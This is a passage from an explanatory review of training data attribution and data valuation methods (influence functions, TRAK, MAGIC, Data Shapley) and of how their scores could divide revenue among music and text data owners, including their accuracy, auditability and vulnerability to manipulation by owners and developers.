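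Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random 1% portions of the training data. Its LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. If predictions and results are roughly normally distributed, as Vary and colleagues found in similar tests, an LDS of 0.96 means the method puts about 91% of pairs of subsets in the right order, and 0.25 means about 58%. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the loss almost exactly, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

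The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because it tests predictions about one particular model, while TRAK averages over several models to predict a typical one. But that can't explain the whole gap, since TRAK and EK-FAC also have a low LDS in many tests against averaged models. In the tests by Vary and colleagues, for example, EK-FAC averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 for GPT-2.

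MAGIC's main drawback is that explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining the 200 music clips that Zhang and colleagues studied would take as much computation as 600 to 1,000 training runs, whereas they trained only 23 models to measure the effects of 22 catalogues directly. Retraining is therefore the better choice when there are few owners and many outputs, while MAGIC is more useful for scoring a million songs on a few disputed outputs.

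MAGIC also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard ones don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect that examples had during those steps.

The high LDS may also not carry over to an artist's catalogue, because similar songs can substitute for one another. A random deletion of 1% removes both songs in a nearly identical pair only about once in 10,000 tries, so a method could score very well on this test while badly underestimating the effect of removing the pair. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted up to 20% of the data and found that accuracy fell as they deleted more, but they also chose what to delete at random.

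### Where cheaper methods go wrong

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) derives the error from each of TRAK's three main approximations. The formula that replaces leave-one-out retraining adds very little error. Treating the model's output as a linear function of its parameters can produce an error as large as the influence itself. Using a random matrix to reduce the gradients' dimensions adds more error, especially to the most important scores. If the method keeps a fraction r of the dimensions, a training example's score for a query identical to it shrinks in proportion to r, while its scores for unrelated queries shrink only in proportion to √r.

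A simulated classifier with 200 parameters illustrates this. The measure is a low score for an identical query (the 5th percentile) divided by a high score for an unrelated query (the 95th percentile). A ratio above 1 means that the method separates the two groups well.

| Score | Low identical ÷ high unrelated |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear approximation | 1.49 |
| TRAK, keeping half the dimensions | 1.11 |
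| TRAK, keeping a quarter | 0.89 |
| TRAK, keeping a tenth | 0.42 |

At these two percentiles, the linear approximation made the scores for identical queries 60% to 80% too large. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions made them about 60% too small. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate highly influential examples from weak ones if it keeps enough dimensions, but that its exact ranking can be wrong. The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't establish that even this separation holds in a large generative model.

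Methods that follow the training run have other weaknesses. Deng and colleagues, who derived the formula for the AdamW optimiser, divide the errors into three groups: mismatches between the formula and the actual training process, approximations in the calculation, and hardware effects such as rounding, which were small. After they corrected the optimiser mismatch, most of the remaining error came from errors in estimating how far the parameters would move.

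The straight-line approximation adds an error at each step, and larger steps add larger errors, which is why the scores for the Llama model were less accurate at high learning rates. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation with retraining fell even further, from 0.79 to 0.09. The errors also build up over the rest of training, so two songwriters' scores could differ greatly in reliability only because the developer trained on one's songs in the first week and the other's in the last.

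### Larger models and full pretraining

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on three language models of increasing size. The researchers trained each model further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the changes in loss on 64 held-out passages. A dash means the method needed more memory or disk space than the researchers allowed.

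| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, full gradients | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW formula, 8,192 gradient entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

A correlation of 0.63 is impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters, because these are the effects of single passages. However, each run had only 16 training steps and a low learning rate, the conditions under which Deng and colleagues found the smallest errors. The runs covered about 65,000 tokens, while the pretraining of a large language model covers trillions. They also used a fixed seed, so the results concern one model rather than the average across seeds.

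Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained new ones without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, to test whether the models had learned it from those sentences. They also checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the pattern or fact. This is a more realistic test of what a model learns in pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of any effect.

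Scoring data with a small model takes less computation, but the scores may not be reliable for a large one. *dattri-LLM* found that SOURCE did better than EK-FAC on GPT-2 but worse on Qwen2.5, so a test on a small model can favour the wrong method for a larger one. There is some evidence that small models can help to choose training data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested MATES, which uses a small BERT model to estimate how useful each text would be to a language model with a billion parameters. The chosen data worked about as well as data chosen by gradient similarity, with about a tenth of the computation. But two methods can choose equally useful data while giving individual texts very different scores.

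### Why finding the right examples is not enough

Many benchmarks check whether a method finds examples that researchers have planted or labelled. These benchmarks need little or no retraining, so they are practical for large models. Jiao and colleagues compared methods on three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to the passages that support them. The table shows some of their results, with the first row for a model with a billion parameters and the others for Llama-3.1-8B.

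| Task and measure | BM25 | Similarity of internal states | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data: average accuracy (random choice: 49.8%) | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| Finding toxic examples: AUPRC | – | 0.989 | 0.567 |
| The same, with safe replies to toxic prompts added: AUPRC | – | 0.585 | 0.442 |
| Tracing facts: share of supporting passages in the top 50 | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

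No method was best at everything. When the researchers chose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity did slightly worse than the average of three random choices on all three target tests. The fact-tracing result also depended on how they built the test. In earlier benchmarks, the supporting passages shared many words with the query, which helped BM25. When Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the passages (such as Microsoft with Google), BM25 fell behind. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes the same conflict between benchmarks, and its own benchmark changes one property of the training text at a time.

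The toxicity test shows why success at such tasks is weak evidence of influence. In the harder version, WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe text, outperformed every attribution method. It reached an AUPRC of 0.817 without using any information about the model under study. It scored well by recognising toxic text, but it doesn't measure how much a given example changed the model. In the paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues similarly say that the connection between such tasks and counterfactual prediction is often unclear.

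Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the examples that attribution methods had ranked highest. Removing the 30 most suspicious examples made the model safer, and removing highly ranked passages changed its factual answers. These results are better evidence that the methods find influential examples. But they concern the combined effect of the group, so they don't show whether the first example on the list mattered twice or a hundred times as much as the second.

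### Ranking, sign and size

A method can rank examples correctly and still get the signs and sizes of their effects wrong. A developer looking for mislabelled data mainly needs the ranking, because someone can inspect the top-ranked examples. A songwriter who wants to know whether her song made an output more or less likely needs the sign. Anyone dividing money in proportion to scores needs the relative sizes as well, because two methods can rank the owners identically and still give them different shares.

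The LDS is a somewhat stricter test than a search for mislabelled data, because it adds up scores before ranking the subsets, but it still can't show where zero should be. In the energy model, the exact removal scores for songs A to D are 2, −0.5, −1 and 1. These scores rank the four pairs of songs perfectly, and they still do if 1 is added to each score. But if only positive scores earn money, adding 1 lowers A's share from 67% to 55% and raises B's from nothing to 9%, even though B lowers the prediction.

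To check the signs, testers have to remove individual examples or catalogues and retrain enough times to distinguish small effects from zero. To check the sizes, they can plot the measured effects against the predicted ones. The points should lie along a straight line through zero with a slope of 1. A rank correlation of 1 is a weaker test because it only requires the measured and predicted effects to rise together. If owners share a fixed sum, the slope doesn't matter, but the line must still be straight and pass through zero.

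MAGIC's predictions come close to this standard for random deletions from fairly small training runs. A payment scheme would need the same evidence for the catalogues it pays for. Getting that evidence means removing whole catalogues, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 22 artists, and comparing the measured effects with the predicted ones.

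## How are attribution scores turned into a value for each data owner?

Even an accurate score for every catalogue on every clip doesn't tell a platform how to divide its revenue. The platform has to take four more steps:

1. Choose a utility function U, such as the accuracy or the revenue of a model trained on a given set of data.
2. Add up the effects over many queries, giving more weight to common requests.
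3. Group the training examples by owner.
4. Divide the total among the owners.

Dividing the value among owners is difficult because catalogues can substitute for one another. Suppose catalogues A and B are identical, and a music generator earns 10 if its developer trains it on either or both. Catalogue C always adds 4, so all three together earn 14. Removing only A or only B leaves earnings unchanged, while removing only C lowers them by 4, so the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 4. A developer that paid these amounts would keep 10 of the 14 and give the owners of A and B nothing, although removing both catalogues would lower its earnings by 10.

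### The Shapley value

The Shapley value gives each owner the average of what that owner adds to the total over all orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For n owners, the formula for owner i is

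φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)], summed over all sets S of other owners

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before owner i. The second is i's marginal contribution to S. Catalogue A contributes 10 to the empty set (weight 1/3) and 10 to C alone (weight 1/6). It contributes nothing to any set that includes B, so its value is 10/3 + 10/6 = 5.

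The leave-one-out score, which influence functions approximate, measures an owner's marginal contribution when all the other owners are already included. The Shapley value also averages over smaller sets of owners. So catalogue A can have an influence score of 0 and a Shapley value of 5, and both can be exact. The 0 is what the platform would lose if only A withdrew, and a tough negotiator could use it against A and then against B. The 5 is a proposal for A's fair share, which A might not be able to obtain by bargaining.

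*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley value to training data, with the model's performance as the utility. A participant can be a single example or a set of examples, and this choice affects the payments. Suppose three identical songs earn 12 in total, whether the model is trained on one of them or all three. One artist owns two of the songs and a second artist owns the third. If each song counts as a participant, each is worth 4, so the first artist gets 8 and the second gets 4. If each artist counts as a participant, both get 6. Counting songs separately therefore gives owners a reason to submit copies.

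### The case for its fairness

The argument that the Shapley value is fair rests on four conditions, or axioms, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, set out as follows:

- Dummy player: an owner who adds the same amount to every set receives that amount.
- Symmetry: two owners who would add equal amounts to every set of the others receive equal values.
- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two utilities, each owner's value is the same weighted sum of the two values.
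- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of the full data.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions for every utility function. In the example, three of them are enough to determine the values. C is a dummy player, so it must receive 4. Efficiency leaves 10 for A and B, and symmetry gives them 5 each. Linearity allows a platform to calculate values for each query and add them up. It also means that the values depend on the mix of queries. If the requests that C helps with became twice as common, C's value would rise from 4 to 8 and the total from 14 to 18, increasing C's share from 29% to 44%.

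In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) do not consider efficiency essential in machine learning. Wang and Jia explain that a utility such as accuracy often has no direct relation to money, and that someone looking for bad data needs only a ranking. The rules that meet the other three conditions are called semivalues, and they differ only in how they weight marginal contributions to sets of different sizes. In the example, A's average contribution is 10 when no one else has joined, 5 when one other owner has, and 0 when both have.

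| Rule | Weight with no others | Weight with one other | Weight with two others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Data Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

Beta Shapley has two parameters that shift weight towards smaller or larger sets, and setting them to 4 and 1 favours smaller sets. Data Banzhaf weights every set equally, so the set sizes with the most possible sets have the most influence on the score. Its scores match the Shapley values in this example only by coincidence. With a third identical catalogue, each of the three would get 3.3 under Shapley but 2.5 under Banzhaf, which would leave 2.5 of the total 14 undistributed.

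A platform could rescale any of these values to add up to its revenue, but that would break another condition. Scaling the Beta Shapley values down from a total of 20 to 14 would give C only 2.8, although C adds 4 to every set. Efficiency is therefore easy to give up when looking for mislabelled data, but much harder when sharing revenue.

### Credit along a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, values data for one particular model without training others. It does so by dividing the credit for each training step separately. At step t, the model has parameters θₜ and trains on a small batch of examples. For any subset S of the batch, the utility is the fall in the query's loss if only S had contributed to the update:

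Uₜ(S) = ℓ(q; θₜ) − ℓ(q; θₜ − η Σ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)), with the sum over the examples z in S

The paper uses the change in loss, so its formulas have the opposite sign. Each example gets a Shapley value at every step that uses it, and because Shapley values are linear, they can be added up over the run.

Checking every subset of every batch would still take too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate the utility. Their first-order version gives example z the credit

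η ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z)

which is the inner product that TracIn adds up over checkpoints. The second-order version subtracts

(η²/2) ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H_q Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with the sum over all examples z′ in the batch

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. This term reduces the credit of examples that push the model in the same direction as others in the batch.

The tempo model shows how much this correction can matter. Suppose the model guesses 120 beats per minute, the query is a song at 140, and training songs A and B are both at 140. The step size is 0.5, and the gradients in a batch are added together. If A and B are in the same batch, the guess rises to 140 and the query's loss falls from 200 to 0. The first-order version credits each song with 200, for a total of twice the actual fall. The second-order version credits each with 100, so the total matches the actual fall.

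But if A is in one batch and B in the next, A moves the guess to 130 and gets a value of 150, then B moves it to 135 and gets 37.5. The songs are identical and both values are exact, but A's value is four times B's because A came first. The symmetry axiom applies only within each step, so this doesn't violate it. Repeated passes through the data in random order would reduce the difference, but that isn't possible if the model is trained on each song only once.

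Wang and colleagues tested the method while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, without its copyrighted parts. The first-order approximation of a step's utility was generally within 10% of the true figure, and the second-order one within 4%. The first-order version took about as long as ordinary training, because it reuses quantities that training already calculates, and the second-order version took about twice as long. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. When the researchers removed those texts and retrained the model, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence about the signs of the values for large groups of texts, but not about the values' magnitudes.

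In another test, the researchers used GPT-4 to write new passages on the same topic as a training text, then checked how highly each method ranked the original among about 320,000 texts. The original's average rank was 142 with second-order In-Run Data Shapley, 292 with influence functions and 20,917 with BM25. Wang and colleagues conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when an output doesn't closely resemble their work. The result shows that In-Run Data Shapley can link texts that share few words, but a high rank doesn't establish whether a royalty is due or how large it should be.

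Like the ideal form of TracIn, the method needs the queries before training starts, and Wang and colleagues likewise suggest using saved checkpoints for later queries. Their fast calculations also assume plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that they don't carry over directly to Adam, a widely used optimiser. Deng and colleagues' results for AdamW suggest that this mismatch could seriously distort the values.

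### What the axioms leave open

The axioms apply only after someone has chosen the utility. If an analyst squared every utility in the catalogue example, the models would still rank in the same order, so the developer would train and release the same one. But C's share would rise from 29% to 35%.

Diehl and Wilson measured similar effects on five real datasets. In one experiment, they treated models trained on fewer than a minimum number of records as untrained, and varied this minimum from zero to a tenth of the dataset. For the median record in the credit dataset, the gap between the highest and lowest payout was about five times the average payout, and for some records it was up to 15 times. Leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because they never use small sets, but they give A and B nothing.

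The problem should be less severe for a developer who adapts an existing generator to licensed catalogues. The generator works before it is trained on any of them, so even the smallest set of catalogues has a well-defined utility.

Linearity raises a different problem, because revenue may not be a sum over queries. Suppose catalogue X lets a generator handle one kind of request and catalogue Y lets it handle three others. Adding up values by query would assign 3 to X and 9 to Y out of a revenue of 12. But if customers subscribe only when all four kinds work, neither catalogue earns anything alone, and the Shapley value splits the actual revenue equally, with 6 for each. Query-level scores would then divide the money wrongly even if every score were exact.

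One can also reject linearity as a condition of fairness. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* notes that relaxing it leads to the Least Core. This rule minimises the largest shortfall between what any group of owners receives and what it could earn alone. It also gives 5, 5 and 4 in the catalogue example, but the two rules can differ, and someone who doesn't accept linearity can't use the axioms to choose between them.

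Shapley values are also not a reliable guide to which data a buyer should license. If a developer could afford only two of the three catalogues and chose the two with the highest Shapley values, A and B, it would earn 10. It would earn 14 with C and either of the others. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the utility, comparing datasets by their Shapley values can be no better than guessing. Two utilities, such as performance on two different validation sets, can produce identical Shapley values even when a different dataset is better under each. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) finds that choosing data by Shapley values for validation accuracy is sometimes no better than choosing at random.

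### How much the values change

Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so those rankings were almost entirely noise. For Banzhaf values, it was 0.856. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each size of subset of the training data. There are few very small and very large subsets, so each one counts heavily, as does the noise in the model trained on it. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight.

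It is also easier to estimate, because it equals the average performance of models trained with an example minus that of models trained without it, so every trained model helps to estimate every value. A reproducible ranking isn't necessarily a fair division, though. These values were also for single images, and whole catalogues should have larger effects that are easier to distinguish from noise.

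The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the seed. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* uses eight small datasets to compare values based on accuracy with values based on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On breast cancer data, the two sets of Shapley values had a Kendall's τ of 0.95. On credit data, it was −0.47, so the two measures ranked about 73% of pairs of data points in opposite orders. Banzhaf values were more stable on the credit data, with a τ of 0.87, but less stable than Shapley values on one other dataset. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network also changed the Shapley rankings, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.82 on four datasets.

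An owner's value also depends on what else is in the dataset. In the catalogue example, A's value falls from 5 to 3.3 when a third identical catalogue is added. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) therefore proposes averaging an owner's value over many datasets drawn from the same source. That average would suit a long-term licence better than a value tied to one dataset, if the parties can agree on what future datasets will look like.

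If a platform uses influence functions instead of retraining, each owner's share also depends on the method's settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds that many attribution methods are highly sensitive to such settings, and that the best choice varies from case to case. In the four-song model of musical energy, songs A and D had influence scores of 0.4 and 0.5. If only positive scores earn money, A gets 44%. Adding damping of 3 changes the scores to 0.25 and 0.2, and A's share rises to 56%. Checking which setting is right usually requires the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. The paper offers a way to choose the damping without retraining, but doesn't offer one for the other settings.

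### Blending several scores into one price

Some researchers respond to the disagreement between methods by combining them. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose the formula

price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × blended score)

where β sets how much quality affects the price. By default, the blended score gives a weight of 25% to text quality, 35% to the leave-one-out effect of a data source on a small substitute model, 20% to influence and 20% to the Shapley value. The formula first rescales each component so that the lowest source gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

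Rescaling scores to a 0-to-1 range discards their original size, which is needed to set a price. In the catalogue example, the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 4 become 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley values of 5, 5 and 4 become 1, 1 and 0, so C's value falls from slightly below the others to zero. An equal blend of the two rescaled sets would give all three catalogues 0.5, although neither rule values them equally.

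Xu and colleagues tested the blend on three kinds of text, with only 12 training examples for each, and compared its ranking of sources with the leave-one-out effects on the substitute model. The blend had an average rank correlation of 0.483 with these effects, while the leave-one-out component alone had 0.986. The researchers acknowledge that the component's correlation is high because they compared it with essentially the same quantity. The test therefore can't show which method better predicts the value of data to a real language model.

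Influence had a correlation of −0.932. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tiny sample and the sensitivity of the Hessian may explain this, but a reversed sign is a simpler explanation. Their printed formula gives a change in validation loss, so a positive score means the data made the model worse. If their software follows the formula, the blend pays sources more for data that harms the model.

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, multiply a gradient-based measure of quality by ratings for verification, the contributor's reputation and how recent the data are. Within their suggested ranges, an unverified newcomer might get 0.25 for verification and 0.4 for reputation, and an established contributor with peer-reviewed data 0.85 and 0.8. Even if their data were identical, the newcomer's weight would be about a seventh of the established contributor's. This difference doesn't measure an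 effect on the model, though a buyer may reasonably pay more for data from a trusted source. Zahn and colleagues say that their weight is not a marginal contribution in the Shapley sense.

Xu and colleagues also give each source a 95% confidence interval, calculated as the mean of its leave-one-out, influence and Shapley components plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √3. They describe it as a heuristic, not a calibrated interval, which matters to anyone using it to set a price range, because it measures only how far the three methods disagree. Catalogue A would have a wide interval because its leave-one-out score is 0 and its Shapley value is 5, although both are exact. Three methods that use the same substitute model and validation set could agree closely, giving a narrow interval, and all be wrong.

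The interval may not contain the score that sets the price. If all three components were 0.9 and text quality were 0.1, the interval would run from 0.9 to 0.9, but the blended score would be 0.7. To measure the uncertainty in an owner's share, a platform would have to choose one rule for dividing the money, then recalculate the share with new training seeds and samples of user queries.

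## Can an outsider check the scores, and can an interested party change them?

Outsiders need much more than a formula to repeat a platform's calculation of attribution scores. A platform could still tell creators that anyone who doubts its scores can check them, because the formulas for influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley are public and researchers have released software that computes them.

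| What a rerun needs | Why | What a creator usually has |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | A song's rank depends on the other songs, and so does the Hessian | Her own songs |
| The trained model | Gradients depend on its parameters | Permission to enter prompts |
| Checkpoints, step sizes and the order of the data | TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC follow the training run | Nothing |
| The specification | Without it, the rerun may estimate a different quantity | Whatever the developer has published |
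| Computing power | Every training example needs a gradient, or the model needs retraining | A personal computer |

An auditor with a mandate from a contract or a regulator could get all five, provided the mandate names them. Checkpoints require the most planning because the developer has to save them during training, so a right of audit agreed on after training may come too late.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* studies outsiders who lack the trained model, and gives the music generator Suno as an example of a system they can only query. It assumes they have the full training set, citing laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a songwriter can't compute a gradient from a summary, so the study's outsiders have more usable data than most creators do.

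### Substitute models

An outsider who has the data but not the model can train a substitute model on the same data and use it to calculate scores. The researchers did this with TRAK, then measured the scores' LDS by retraining the target model on 50 random subsets of the data.

| Target model | Substitute | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller version, a quarter of the parameters | 0.28 |
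| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet, 1.5% of the parameters | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Multilayer perceptron | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 0.46 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.45 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, two thirds of the parameters | 0.16 |

The paper's results support only a weaker version of its conclusion that an outsider needs to know the model's architecture family but can guess the details. The paper gives ResNet as an example of a family, yet ResNet-18 was a much worse substitute for ResNet-9 than a network with 1.5% of the parameters. Adding three layers to the music model also lowered the LDS by more than a third.

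Querying the target hardly helped. The researchers trained some substitutes to imitate its outputs, but this raised the LDS for ResNet-18 only from 0.099 to 0.105. Two models can produce similar outputs and still have very different gradients.

Even a substitute with exactly the right design is a poor tool for catching a dishonest developer, because its scores are inaccurate too. If a label's substitute gives its catalogue 3% of the credit and the developer reports 1%, the label can't tell which is wrong. These results also don't show how a particular model came to produce a disputed clip, because the LDS doesn't evaluate attribution for one specific model, as the researchers acknowledge. A GPT-2 model that had never trained on the texts in question even had a slightly better LDS (0.18) than the one that had (0.16).

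### How owners can raise their scores

Once scores determine payments, owners have a reason to submit data that score well. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied an owner who supplies 100 of 11,000 training images and alters them too slightly for anyone to notice. For each test query, the 100 most influential training examples earned a fixed amount. Many attribution methods give unusual examples high scores, and some of the alterations exploited this.

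With influence functions and a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the owner's share of the payments rose from 0.98% to 6.31%. With TRAK and a larger image network, it rose from 0.95% to 1.76%. On a small text generator, an owner of 20 altered passages out of 6,274 increased their share from 0.35% to 0.92%. The researchers report that random alterations of the same size had almost no effect. That was true in two of the three settings they checked, but with the larger image network random alterations raised the share to 1.25%, so chance may explain part of the increase there.

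Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found a similar weakness in systems where participants, such as hospitals, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. One of ten participants added a little synthetic data to its training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised its share of the credit from 5.5% to 16.8% and moved it from tenth place to second, while the shared model's accuracy barely changed. In each of nine combinations of dataset and network, the participant rose from last place to somewhere between second and seventh. A standard filter for suspicious updates flagged it in at most 2% of training rounds, whereas picking a participant at random would have flagged it in 10%.

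Some of that extra credit may have been deserved, since a participant who improves the shared model should get a higher score. The synthetic data covered classes that were scarce or missing in the participant's own data, and in one combination the model's accuracy rose by seven percentage points. But in another, accuracy fell by four points and the participant still climbed from tenth place to seventh.

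Distributed systems also give data owners a second opportunity to manipulate their scores. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that the main model already exists when valuation starts, and that owners can misreport their data in the extra training runs that determine the values.

### Copies and false names

The Shapley value rewards a much simpler tactic, entering the same data twice under different names. Suppose two owners have identical data worth 10 to a developer, so each gets 5. If the first owner enters a second copy under another name, the 10 is split three ways. The first owner then collects 6.67, and the second owner's share falls from 5 to 3.33. The table shows the first owner's total under different rules.

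| Copies the first owner enters | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, rescaled to pay out 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 3.75 | 7.50 |

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general version of this result. If extra data bring diminishing returns and copies add nothing, a second copy never lowers an owner's total Shapley value and can raise it, but leaves the owner's total Banzhaf value unchanged. If a platform rescales Banzhaf values to add up to its revenue, however, identical participants again get equal shares of the full 10, and an owner gains as much from copying as under Shapley.

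A platform can try to merge copies before it divides the money. Burnat and Davidson tested this in a simulated market with eight owners who each held 60 examples (*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, 2026). An owner who entered near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest amount. When the platform grouped similar examples and valued each group as one participant, that owner earned 0.96 times the honest amount.

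Merging doesn't help when an owner splits her data without copying any of it. Suppose two owners' data are worth something only together, like the two languages of a translation set, so each owner gets half the value. The first owner enters her data in two parts under two names. If the developer needs all three parts, each name gets a third, and the first owner collects two thirds. The parts don't resemble one another, so the platform has nothing to merge. In the simulated market, an owner who split her data earned 1.60 times as much as she would have honestly without merging, and 1.61 times as much with it. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this kind of splitting a shell company attack.

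Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in all cases. The platform therefore needs to know who is behind each name or charge a fee for each one. In the translation example, a second name adds a sixth of the total value and a third adds a twelfth, so a fee of a tenth of the total would stop the owner at two names. A collecting society with registered members can identify owners more easily than an open marketplace can, because it already has some record of who its members are.

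Careless merging can make the problem worse. When the simulated platform often grouped unrelated owners' data by mistake and split each group's money equally among its names, the owner with false names earned up to 2.46 times the honest amount. The right similarity threshold also depended on the data. A strict threshold worked for images, but for news texts it missed so many near-copies that the owner earned 1.78 times the honest amount. In music, a loose threshold might group two honest recordings of the same folk song.

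### How developers can lower a payment

A developer can reduce what it pays without falsifying any numbers, because the owners' shares depend on the dividing rule, behaviour and grouping it chooses. Finding the most favourable choice takes little extra work, since most of the computation in a Shapley calculation goes into training models on different subsets of the data. Once those models exist, the developer can rescore them under many performance measures and publish the result it likes best. Diehl and Wilson tried 100 settings for the relative cost of two kinds of classification error, all within a narrow range. They show that a valuer can efficiently search such a set for the option that most favours a chosen group, and warn that transparency alone may not be enough, since a published formula doesn't reveal how many others the developer tried first. People even make some of these choices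 without noticing. For example, the software package OpenDataVal ignores subsets of fewer than five records by default.

The developer can also keep the formula and change the model. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, trained image classifiers so that a training image of their choice would have the highest influence score. They succeeded for 64% of the chosen images on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on a dataset of pets, with a loss of no more than three percentage points in accuracy. An auditor who recalculated the scores from the finished model would get the same ranking, because the developer had calculated them correctly. To detect the manipulation, the auditor would need records of the training.

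These success rates come from linear classifiers on top of fixed image features, so they may not carry over to a music generator. Yadav and colleagues also prove that the scores of some examples can't be manipulated, whatever the model. A developer who invents the scores outright is more likely to be caught, because genuine influence scores in a linear model follow a mathematical pattern that made-up numbers would usually break, and an auditor who can submit enough test queries can check for it.

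### What the safeguards leave open

Fixing the specification in advance prevents a developer from changing it after seeing who gains. It offers less protection if the developer has already run the search and proposes the version it selected as a neutral standard. Owners should therefore agree on the specification before anyone has calculated values, or have someone test the alternatives for them. However, publishing the specification lets owners know which calculation to target. Gao and colleagues assume that their participant knows the type of scoring method, because operators often document it publicly.

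Reporting several methods together makes selective choices easier to see. But methods often disagree even when everyone is honest, so disagreement doesn't prove manipulation. Methods can also agree when the data has been manipulated. Wang and colleagues, who altered the training images, designed one of their attacks using gradient similarity, but the altered images still at least doubled the owner's share when the developer used influence functions, TRAK or Data Shapley.

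Independent auditors can check a developer's published scores, but their computing power limits how thoroughly. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, note that one earlier project trained three million image classifiers to obtain accurate scores. An auditor could train far fewer models on random subsets of the data and measure how well the developer's scores predict those models' behaviour. This test wouldn't expose a developer who halved every score to halve its payments. The prediction error would rise, but the auditor wouldn't know how low it could have been.

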